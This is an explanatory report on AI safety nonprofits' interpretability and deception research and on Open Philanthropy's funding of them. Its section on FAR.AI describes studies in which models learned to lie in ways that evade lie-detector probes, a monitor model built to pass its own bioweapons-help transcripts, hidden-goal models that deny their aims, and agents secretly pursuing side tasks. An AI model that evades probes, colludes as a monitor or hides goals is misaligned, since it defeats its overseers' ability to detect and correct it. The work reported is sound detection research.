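FAR.AI's staff break the safeguards of commercial models, study whether AI can talk people into harmful beliefs, and run workshops for researchers and policymakers. Interpretability has never been its main focus. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The announcement lists interpretability among FAR.AI's past achievements. For the expansion, it mentions robustness, deception and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

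FAR.AI's interpretability researchers have been fairly critical of other people's explanations of neural networks. In July 2024 they searched for the inputs on which published circuits performed worst, and found that Redwood's circuit for sentences about Mary and John could fail to match GPT-2 small even on harmless sentences. The network they have explained most thoroughly themselves is much smaller than GPT-2 small.

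### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by trial and error, without being programmed to plan ahead. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and lost 0.1 for every step.

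Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design solve more levels when given time before the first move. This time is divided into "thinking steps", in which the network repeatedly sees the same picture and its moves have no effect. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent.

To find out how the network used the time, the team trained probes to predict, from the activity at each square, which way the player would later push a box from there. The probes correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activity and checked whether the moves changed to match.

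Write h for the activity at a square and p for the probe's weights for "up", so that the probe's reading is h · p. The smallest edit that raises the reading to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p · (α − h · p) / (p · p).

In an invented example with p = (3, 4) and h = (−1, 2), the reading is 5. To raise it to 30, the researcher adds p multiplied by (30 − 5)/25 = 1. This gives h′ = (2, 6), with a reading of 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30.

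Editing the box probe's reading redirected the player 49 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when the team tried every alternative direction and counted an edit as successful if it worked in any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. A probe for the player's own route also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7 per cent of the time. The plan that drives the network's behaviour is therefore mostly about the boxes.

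The researchers also studied why the player on some levels walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces the score. They called this pacing and suspected that it gave the network extra computation before a push it could not undo. They collected 13,702 loops and found several signs that it did.

- Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level.
- Plans are worse when a loop begins. The probe's predictions scored 51 out of 100 at those moments, against 68 at the same point in other games, and they improved 60 per cent faster per step during loops.
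- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops.
- When the team replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player went on to follow the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- The team trained new versions that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. As standing still became cheaper, it replaced more of the walking, while the total time spent stalling stayed about the same.

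Together these findings make a good case, since several come from interventions, not just observation. The researchers acknowledged that a few loops are probably accidents.

In 2024 the team also reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search, meaning that it did not generate several plans and choose the best. They had found no sign of two plans existing at once. A year later they looked at the weights and found competing plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each covering the whole board, and identified 59 of them as path channels. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

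The network builds a plan roughly as follows.

1. Small patterns of weights mark likely first moves next to the boxes and likely last moves next to the targets.
2. Other patterns extend these marks a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The patterns for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extending patterns carry these back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.
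4. If two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Since there are more path channels, they also tried a random 37 of those, and the rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels directly changed the player's move 86 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best result with a probe. When the researchers strengthened the extending patterns by a factor of 1.4, the player solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

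This is one of the better results in mechanistic interpretability because it covers most of an algorithm and enabled the researchers to do something new with the network. Taufeeque and colleagues also think it settles whether a network can learn to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. That possibility worries safety researchers because the learned goal might differ from the intended one. Here the difference was harmless. Training penalised long routes, but the network's plans do not record length, and the network takes short routes only because they connect first.

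Whether the success would carry over to language models is much less clear. The Sokoban network is less than a fiftieth the size of GPT-2 small, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so a person can practically see the plan. Even so, the team could not interpret 21 of the network's channels.

### Probes that catch lies

FAR.AI's more recent work on model internals is mostly about deception. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by its deception team, gives reasons close to those Apollo's founders gave in 2023. The usual way to catch a lying model is to have another language model read its transcripts, but that monitor may be too weak or untrustworthy. The team built a model that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always passed its own when they contained help with biological weapons. A probe cannot collude in this way because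 it has no goals.

The team also disagrees with Redwood's emphasis on AI control, which it regards as a last layer of defence. It thinks developers should still try to produce aligned models. A lie detector would be useful for that during training as well as afterwards.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a detector makes a model honest or just better at hiding. They wrote a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They then simulated cheap human labellers, who prefer a pleasant lie unless a probe flags it, and expensive ones, who review whatever the probe flags. An unflagged lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1 and a flagged lie earns −1. The chance that the labellers prefer the truth is

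e^(reward for truth) / (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie)).

An unflagged lie therefore beats the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a flagged one about 12 per cent. The model's best strategy is still to lie in ways the probe misses.

Some models learned to evade the probe. Over 85 per cent of answers could be deceptive after training with a method that lets the model try out its own answers. The same method produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if the researchers kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. A method that learns only from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector based on sparse autoencoders and found that it generally did worse than a plain probe, which was similar to Apollo's finding.

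*Among Us* (2025) had language models play a game of social deception and found two autoencoder features that were good at detecting lies. Changing those features did not make the models lie less.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on models with up to 405 billion parameters, using probes set to catch 99 per cent of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest. But when the probes were trained on a different kind of conversation, they raised so many false alarms that the method became impractical.

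FAR.AI responded by collecting far more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by yes or no, so a transcript can contain both a lie and an honest answer, in either order. Every falsehood contradicts something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label does not depend on which model is speaking.

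The researchers then tried the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside the one their user had set. After each action by an agent, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user had not asked for. They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer and compared the probe's scores for the two. Apollo's interpretability team came up with the idea of adding a follow-up question, so some of that team's work has continued at another nonprofit.

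The usual measure of such a detector is the chance that it scores a random bad action higher than a random good one. For the best probe this was 98.7 per cent on one set of tasks and 98.0 per cent on another, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 per cent for the best language model reading the transcript. Even this small gap matters when false alarms have to be rare. With one false alarm per hundred good steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a strong outside monitor. It was also far cheaper to run. However, the monitors did not have access to the agents' reasoning, and would be harder to beat if they did.

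Probes have not yet been shown to detect hidden goals better than simpler methods do. When a lying model and an honest one give the same denial, only a method that looks inside them, such as a probe, should be able to tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes scored above 90 per cent on five of the eight and 63 per cent on the worst. The researchers also tried a much simpler check, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This check did about as well, with a median score of 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for one of the best probes.

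One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company, but only to users on a business account. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies when the model denied this to business users, but only 2 per cent when it denied it to users on a free account. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different character for free users, and that this character in some sense has no hidden goal. An auditor who never triggers the character with the hidden goal may therefore find nothing.

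FAR.AI's deception work still counts as interpretability in a broad sense, though a probe detects that a model is lying without showing how it came to lie. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI presents this work as scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that produce more than people can check. FAR.AI has continued to publish some mechanistic work, but Stefan Heimersheim, one of the people doing it, has since left. It has arguably made the same move as Google DeepMind's team, from explaining networks to using their internals for a particular safety problem. The change attracted little notice because interpretability was one of FAR.AI's many research areas.

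### Smaller groups

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and by 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. It studies how structure forms during training, using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different settings of the weights work equally well. A central quantity in the theory is how quickly the range of good settings shrinks as the allowed error ε gets smaller. If a model has one weight w and its error is w², the good settings form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the error is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. Under the theory, the second model is simpler, although both have one weight. Apollo's work on degeneracy began from a related observation.

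When it started, Timaeus did not know whether anyone could estimate such quantities for realistic networks. By the end of 2024, it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters. Its researchers had also shown, in work that Murfet co-wrote, that language models' ability to learn from examples in their prompt develops in distinct stages. Timaeus did this work with little money. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, its request for funding, reported that it had enough for six months.

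In 2026 Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, and other leaders there joined researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June as Sequent, and it later changed its name to Resolution. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving was its only funder at the start, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches it is pursuing, alongside game theory and methods for supervising AI systems stronger than their overseers. Timaeus was still releasing models for research in July 2026.

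The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an even more theoretical programme. It wants formal explanations of why networks behave as they do. If its researchers can think of a plausible way for a method to fail, they reject it, often before anyone has tried it. ARC expects to continue this work until it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about tractability. Researchers can stay in the field without thinking highly of its results so far. Jacob Hilton, for example, works at ARC and objected to Nick Cammarata's optimistic essay.

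The nonprofit Transluce builds tools for examining models. In August 2026 it published a report on activation oracles for trillion-parameter models. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity in ordinary words. In the FIBS study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, FAR.AI used oracles from Transluce to investigate the hidden-goal model on which its own probes did worst. Transluce also does work that doesn't involve looking inside models, such as a September report on AI agents that had tried to hack systems on the internet.

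Atticus Geiger leads a smaller group, the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. His theory of causal abstraction is related to Redwood's causal scrubbing. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $737,000 to the group for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme.

### Comparing those that stayed with those that left

| Organisation | Place of interpretability | Models it looked inside | Income |
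|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood (left in 2023) | One of two programmes, then the main one | GPT-2 small and smaller | Philanthropy |
| Conjecture (left in 2023) | One of three directions | Mostly small models | Mostly investors |
| Apollo (left in 2025) | One of two research arms | Mostly toy models and GPT-2 small; probes on a model with 70 billion parameters | Philanthropy; contracts with companies and governments |
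| FAR.AI | One strand among many | A small game-playing network; probes on models with hundreds of billions of parameters | Several foundations and funds; work for the European Commission |
| Timaeus | The whole organisation | Small models, then models with billions of parameters | Philanthropy |

FAR.AI, which has a broad agenda, and Timaeus, which worked on nothing else, both continued with interpretability. A broad agenda may help because an organisation with many projects can let one of them mature slowly. Specialists have a different reason to persist, since giving up their subject would mean closing or starting again. Apollo was in between, with two substantial teams competing for the same money and management attention, and it chose one. Conjecture also had to choose. This is a plausible explanation for why medium-sized programmes are vulnerable, but it rests on very few organisations.

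Model size explains less. FAR.AI's best mechanistic result came from a tiny network, and Apollo gave up interpretability soon after testing probes on a large one. It also doesn't seem to matter whether a group builds shared tools or develops new theory. Transluce makes tools, while Timaeus and ARC develop theory. Apollo's theorists left because Apollo changed course, not because they had lost interest.

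Other income also does not distinguish the nonprofits that kept or took up interpretability from those that moved away from it. FAR.AI has several funders, which presumably makes it easier to keep a project that one of them dislikes. But Apollo had contracts as well as grants, and about nine months of reserves, when its leaders were deciding where to grow. Timaeus at one point had only six months of money and carried on.

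With only seven cases, even a trait shared by every group that left interpretability and none that stayed would prove little. Suppose Redwood, Conjecture and Apollo count as leaving and FAR.AI, Timaeus, ARC and Transluce as staying. If three of the seven share some irrelevant trait, the chance that they are exactly the three that left is 1 in 35. Someone who checked ten unrelated traits of this kind would find at least one perfect match about a quarter of the time. The cases are also not independent, since people, ideas and Open Philanthropy's money moved between them, and groups that tried interpretability and closed quietly are easy to miss.

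The type of interpretability predicts whether the work continued somewhat better than the type of organisation does. Simple detectors have supporters almost everywhere, including among people who left interpretability. Redwood's researchers recommended probes in 2023, Apollo's chief executive put them among the most urgent safety measures in 2025, and FAR.AI has since made them work on much larger models. Redwood and Conjecture decided to move away from interpretability before most of that evidence existed. Attempts to understand networks from the ground up have lasted mainly at organisations founded for that purpose, such as Timaeus, ARC and Goodfire, and the founders' convictions may explain this better than any result does. Timaeus's leaders have since stopped relying solely on that approach in their work at Resolution.

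## How Open Philanthropy responded when its grantees changed direction

In June 2023, about six months after Redwood's leaders lost confidence in interpretability, Open Philanthropy gave the organisation another $5.3 million. Redwood had not yet published anything on AI control. The money was general support, so Redwood could spend it on whatever it did next. Open Philanthropy's reaction to Apollo's change is harder to judge, because both of its known grants to Apollo came before the interpretability team left.

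### The grants beside the changes of agenda

Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures published the amounts in this table. The months for Redwood's grants come from Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records.

| Date | State of the research | Known grant |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Redwood is about to divide its staff between adversarial training and interpretability | Redwood: $9,420,000, general support |
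| August 2022 | Interpretability is becoming Redwood's main programme | Redwood: $10,700,000 over 18 months, general support |
| Winter 2022–23 | Redwood's leaders lose confidence in interpretability | None |
| June 2023 | Redwood is between programmes | Redwood: $5,300,000, general support |
| June 2023 | Apollo has just launched | Apollo: $1,535,480, start-up costs |
| Late 2023 | Redwood takes up AI control | None |
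| May 2024 | Apollo has an evaluations team and an interpretability team | Apollo: $2,178,700, general support |
| Spring 2025 | Apollo's interpretability team leaves | None |
| May 2025 | Redwood works on AI control | Redwood: $1,100,000 for work with outside researchers |
| January 2026 | Apollo becomes a company | None |

Open Philanthropy's grants total $26.5 million for Redwood and $3.7 million for Apollo. Redwood changed its main programme twice, and Open Philanthropy gave it general support after each change.

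### Four possible responses

When a grantee drops a programme, its funder may punish it, tolerate the change or follow it into the new field. The funder may also have steered the grantee there. Each response would leave some public evidence, but that evidence could have other causes.

| Response | Evidence it would leave | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | A final grant, a smaller renewal or no renewal | The grantee shrank, found other money or did not apply |
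| Tolerate | Unrestricted money before the new work has produced results | The funder did not know about the change |
| Follow | Later grants and calls for proposals in the new field | The same research persuaded both of them |
| Steer | Advice, conditions or calls for proposals before the change | The grantee had already decided |

Much of the grantmaking is also not public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's donors, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants because its author does not know the total of the others. Some money also passes through intermediaries. FAR.AI uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers nominated by experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

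Missing grants are particularly easy to misread, because a delay can look like a refusal from outside. In spring 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood, complained that Open Philanthropy had not funded several academics he considered obvious choices, and suspected a bias against academia. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that nobody had rejected them. Steinhardt had sent the names in November and December 2022, when the grantmaker was working full-time on emergency applications from groups that had lost money when FTX collapsed. The grantmaker also admitted to disagreeing with Steinhardt about how much academic research had contributed to alignment, which had probably made contacting those academics a lower priority.

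### Whether Redwood's 2023 grant was a penalty

The 2023 grant was half the size of the one before, but this may not mean that Open Philanthropy was displeased, because Redwood's earlier grants had also paid for Constellation, a Berkeley office that it ran for several AI safety organisations. The anonymous critics who assessed Redwood in spring 2023 estimated that a third of its 2022 grant went to the office. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Constellation a separate $3 million, followed by another $16.75 million in 2024.

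It is therefore fairer to compare the 2023 grant with two thirds of the 2022 grant. Open Philanthropy meant that one to last 18 months, so Redwood's own work received about

(⅔ × $10.7 million) / 18 = $396,000 a month.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a period for the 2023 grant, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

| If the $5.3 million had to last | Money per month | Change from the 2022 grant |
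|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $442,000 | 11% more |
| 18 months | $294,000 | 26% less |
| 24 months | $221,000 | 44% less |

Redwood was also shrinking, from about 20 staff in mid-2022 to ten researchers by the following spring. Even spread over 24 months, the new grant would have provided roughly as much per person as the old one. It would have provided far more per person by late 2023, when only four full-time staff remained.

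The timing also suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't penalize Redwood for changing direction. If the 18 months of funding started in August 2022, it was due to last until February 2024, so the renewal came about eight months early. A funder with serious doubts could have waited to see what Redwood did next.

Open Philanthropy sometimes says publicly that it is ending support for a nonprofit. For example, it described one of its grants to the Center for AI Safety as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. It did not use that phrase in its public descriptions of the grants to Redwood or Apollo.

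The Future of Life Institute also supported Redwood at this point. Its *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023), published that July, announced $500,000 in general support. Redwood had also lost money for reasons unrelated to its research, because FTX's charitable fund had promised it $6.6 million that never arrived.

There seems to be no public record of a general support grant to Redwood after June 2023. Redwood still grew from four full-time staff to twelve by mid-2025, so it must have had savings, other donors or unpublished grants. According to Good Ventures, the May 2025 grant paid for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the funder's 2025 call for proposals. Because this purpose was narrower, Redwood could not have moved the money to an unrelated programme as freely as it could its earlier grants.

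### What the descriptions of the grants show

Open Philanthropy described Apollo differently in its two grants. In June 2023 it put interpretability first among the new organisation's main interests. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) describes Apollo as an organisation that develops evaluations, "with a focus on capability evaluations, interpretability research, and governance". Open Philanthropy used the same words on its own website.

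Open Philanthropy was probably repeating how Apollo Research described itself, rather than losing interest in interpretability a year before Apollo dropped it. In its May 2024 review, Apollo called itself an evaluation organisation and listed its work in the same order: evaluations, interpretability and a small governance team. Apollo still expected its priorities to include using a model's internals to test for deception, as well as more fundamental interpretability research. The second grant was also 42 per cent larger than the first, so Apollo's interpretability team could have grown even if evaluations grew faster.

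The descriptions of Redwood's grants are even less informative. In both 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy called Redwood a nonprofit research institution "focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests", which would fit adversarial training, interpretability or AI control equally well. Redwood's staff also reviewed the 2021 description before publication, so readers can't assume it was the funder's independent assessment.

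Open Philanthropy sometimes revised these entries. An earlier version of the 2021 entry, from Good Ventures, lists two grants totaling $8,790,000 for research that would "improve the long-run future". The later version lists four grants totaling $9,420,000 for research that would "reduce global catastrophic risks". The change in wording probably had nothing to do with Redwood, since the funder had renamed the division responsible for AI grants from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". The revision also added $630,000 to an old entry, so anyone looking only for new entries would have missed the increase.

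### Advice and personal ties

Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy raised concerns several times that Redwood was trying to grow too quickly. In 2023, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, wrote that this had been its most important error. He had worried that waiting for a very clear research plan before growing would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute, but he later decided this was wrong. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, continued to support it even though it had ignored this advice on a basic question of strategy.

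Cotra was more influential in 2023, when her question to Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt led them to start working on AI control. They had already lost confidence in interpretability, so she may have influenced what Redwood worked on next, but she cannot have been the reason it left interpretability.

The critics thought that poorly managed conflicts of interest might partly explain why an organisation as young as Redwood had received so much money. They reported that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a Redwood board member was married to another. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives also sat on Redwood's four-person board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. Cotra had publicly praised Redwood's engineering and management when it launched.

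The critics compared Redwood's funding with that of academic groups. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years and Steinhardt's laboratory $1.1 million over three. Counting money from all sources, the critics estimated that Redwood's annual funding was 3.5 times the Berkeley centre's, and they doubted that its research output was 3.5 times as good. They conceded that Redwood compared better by headcount, since only about half of the centre's researchers worked on the most extreme risks.

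Neel Nanda replied that without Redwood the money would probably not have gone to these other groups. He thought Open Philanthropy was limited by the time it had to assess grants rather than by money. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees because of its ties to Open Philanthropy.

Another reader defended the board seat, arguing that funders often take one and that doing so is responsible. After FTX collapsed, people had criticised its investors for not having board seats. This is a reasonable defence of the seat, but it does not address the personal relationships. A different reader asked who was involved, whether the relationships overlapped with the funding decisions, and whether those grantmakers could have influenced the decisions. The critics had not said, and Thomas's long reply did not discuss the relationships.

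These connections make the 2023 renewal harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's staff saw Redwood's unpublished work and knew its plans, so they could judge the change of direction better than outsiders. They may also have found it harder to refuse people they knew well. Either way, a grantee without such connections could not expect the same patience.

### Other interpretability grants

Open Philanthropy also funded interpretability research elsewhere before and after Redwood left the field. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) announced $14,459,002 for applicants to its 2021 call, mostly academics, but did not list how much of this was for interpretability. One recipient, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received another $562,128 over two years to study how large language models work.

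Some later grants were small and quite speculative. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* records a $100,000 grant in March 2023 for a project led by Alex Tamkin to design a neural network that would be easier to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* records a $230,000 grant for methods meant to work on any kind of model. Open Philanthropy made the second grant mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser.

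In discussing Redwood's funding, the critics had named Christopher Potts of Stanford as an academic doing good interpretability research without Open Philanthropy money. Open Philanthropy funded him two years later, with a gift of $743,500 that Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* dates to April 2025.

Open Philanthropy also gave Timaeus $1,557,000 in two grants for operating expenses. These grants and the $737,000 for Atticus Geiger's group bring the total identifiable interpretability funding in this section to about $3.9 million, just over a third of what Redwood received in August 2022 alone. The total excludes Bau's share of the 2021 call, funding for the nominated researchers whom FAR.AI supports, and anything FAR.AI spent on interpretability from its own general support. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists that support as $2,160,000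 over three years.

*Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations by Manifund, reports that Timaeus received an initial $143,000 in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution. It describes Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution as the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. That is about six times all the known grants to Redwood combined. Resolution has several research programmes, so the grant was not solely for interpretability, but it suggests that the funder had not given up on slow, fundamental research.

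### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave its clearest public statement of priorities in early 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the proposals were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, starred its favourites and marked a few where it would set a high bar for proposals.

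| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the interpretability research was under model transparency, which had more areas than any other group but only one favourite. Half of the areas in the other groups were favourites.

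In model transparency, Open Philanthropy most favoured applying methods that look inside a model to practical tasks, such as steering its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It explained that interpretability had so far had few real-world applications and had rarely beaten methods that look only at a model's behaviour. Redwood's researchers had pressed Nanda on the same point in 2023. Probes, toy models, benchmarks and new ways of finding features were eligible but not starred. Among ways of finding features, it particularly wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders.

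In this group, Open Philanthropy applied its high bar to new network designs that would be easier to interpret. It had funded an attempt at this in Tamkin's 2023 project, so its preferences had probably changed, although it would still consider strong proposals.

One favoured approach outside the group also depended on a model's internals. Researchers would use the structure of a model's activity to estimate how often it would do something so rare that random testing would probably never catch it. This was meant to provide some of the safety benefits of interpretability without people having to understand the model in detail.

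Control evaluations, which test whether safety measures would hold up against an untrustworthy model, were among the favourites too. Open Philanthropy and Redwood appear to have influenced each other here. Redwood had taken up AI control in 2023, before the funder favoured it, but Cotra's question had helped to start that work, and the two organisations had been exchanging ideas for years.

The call is weaker evidence about Apollo, because its deadline was in April 2025, the same spring that the interpretability team left, and Apollo's leaders had already spent months building up evaluations. The funder had also recently launched a separate call for work on improving capability evaluations, so money was available for the work Apollo's leaders chose. But Lee Sharkey's work on parameter decomposition would have fitted the first call's request for alternatives to sparse autoencoders reasonably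 well.

Open Philanthropy said it made its choices mainly because it wanted safety methods for AI agents that might soon do most office work, and methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. It thought the second aim probably required fundamental research, possibly including research that makes models' internal structure easier to understand. It acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought it could still be ready in time if AI progress was slow, society chose to slow it down, or AI assistants sped up the research. Marius Hobbhahn had raised a similar worry about time in January 2025.

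Open Philanthropy warned that the list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well and that its priorities would probably change. Unfamiliarity does not obviously explain why interpretability received only one star, though. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* notes that Max Nadeau, a programme officer on the funder's technical safety team, previously did interpretability research.

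Open Philanthropy does not seem to have commented publicly on Redwood's or Apollo's change of direction, in the call or elsewhere. Its best-known statement on changes of this kind is still from 2017, when Karnofsky said he preferred to bet on people and let their plans change. The 2023 grant to Redwood was consistent with that approach.

### Apollo's search for money

Apollo Research's leaders have complained publicly that they lost time and recruits to fundraising, but not that funders pressed them to drop interpretability. In its first year, Apollo raised philanthropic money from seven sources and won two commercial contracts. It grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months and aimed to keep at least six months of spending in reserve.

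Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo, in May 2024, was not large for an organisation of its size. Divided among 15 people for a year, it would have provided about $145,000 each, including computing and office costs. The critics estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 in salary alone. Pay in London may be lower, but Apollo clearly needed other donors or customers.

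Redwood received $9.42 million when it had perhaps a dozen staff and many people in the field thought there was more money than good projects to spend it on. That period ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, six months before Apollo launched. The difference between the two organisations' grants therefore partly reflects when they started, so it isn't a good measure of how much the funder valued their interpretability research.

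Open Philanthropy was not short of money overall by the time Apollo changed course. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Apollo may have received an undisclosed grant, or may not have needed one. It still expected some philanthropic support after it became a company, but did not say from which donors.

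Even a supportive funder can influence an organisation's research through the size and length of its grants. Apollo's evaluations brought in contracts, while its interpretability team needed donors who would wait years for results. A larger or longer grant might have made it easier to keep both. The 2025 call offered general support for existing nonprofits and money for new teams within them. Most grants were expected to be between $50,000 and $5 million. It is not public whether Apollo applied.

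## Whether small nonprofits are well placed to do interpretability research

Even with a supportive funder, a small nonprofit may be the wrong place for interpretability research if others can do it better. Small nonprofits are best suited to theoretical work, which researchers can often develop on tiny models. They are least suited to auditing the newest commercial models, because the companies that own those models control access to their internals. Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than they first appear, and short-term funding is a larger one.

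### Apollo's case for an organisation outside the AI companies

In December 2024, a few months before its interpretability team left, Apollo Research argued that the field needed a strong research group outside the leading AI companies. It said that better methods had usually come before useful applications, that existing methods had serious flaws, and that most researchers were working in the same directions as the companies. Apollo wanted to run a group that would improve methods, look for ways they fail, and make choices "less correlated with industry research efforts".

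A simple calculation shows why being different could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the approach the companies share has a 30 per cent chance of working, and that one more team would raise this to 32 per cent. If that team instead tries an unrelated approach with only a 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of the two works is

1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37 per cent.

A small nonprofit can make better use of its team by pursuing a less promising approach than by joining the one that companies with large teams already use. This advantage shrinks if both approaches rest on the same mistaken assumption, because they would then tend to fail together. It grows as the companies hire more people, since one more researcher then adds less to their approach. The large teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire are therefore a good argument only against nonprofits that copy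 them.

Apollo's early work on sparse autoencoders was hardly distinctive, because Anthropic was also investing heavily in them. Its work on parameter decomposition was much more distinctive.

Apollo was also free to criticise its own methods. It acknowledged that it had helped develop some of the methods it now found flawed, and it had no product that depended on them. But researchers at companies can be just as critical. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year the team tried to improve results on standard measures, such as how well an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity, and Nanda thinks he learned little from this.

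The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks and found them good at suggesting explanations that the researchers had not thought of. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering vectors did better. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour.) Google does not depend on selling interpretability, though, so its team's candour gives less reason to expect candour from companies that do.

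For-profit companies can also work independently of the large AI developers. A main theme of *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, is that independent research across different companies' models speeds up progress. But Goodfire has close ties to those companies. When it announced its 2025 funding, Anthropic was among the investors, and Goodfire was planning joint projects with developers of leading models. Apollo also had ties to AI companies through its evaluation contracts. A nonprofit without such contracts would be more independent of the AI companies but would depend more on a few donors.

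### The Schmidt Sciences commission

Apollo also had a chance to influence how donors supported the whole field, because a large philanthropic donor had commissioned it to propose a programme for mechanistic interpretability. Lee Sharkey started a review, with other prominent researchers, of the field's unsolved problems to find out what the programme should cover.

The review became *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Apollo put together for Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. About 30 researchers, including Sharkey, wrote it. They came from 18 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, FAR.AI and several universities. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review in September 2025. Apollo, a small nonprofit, brought together researchers from competing companies, which might have been harder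 for one of those companies to do.

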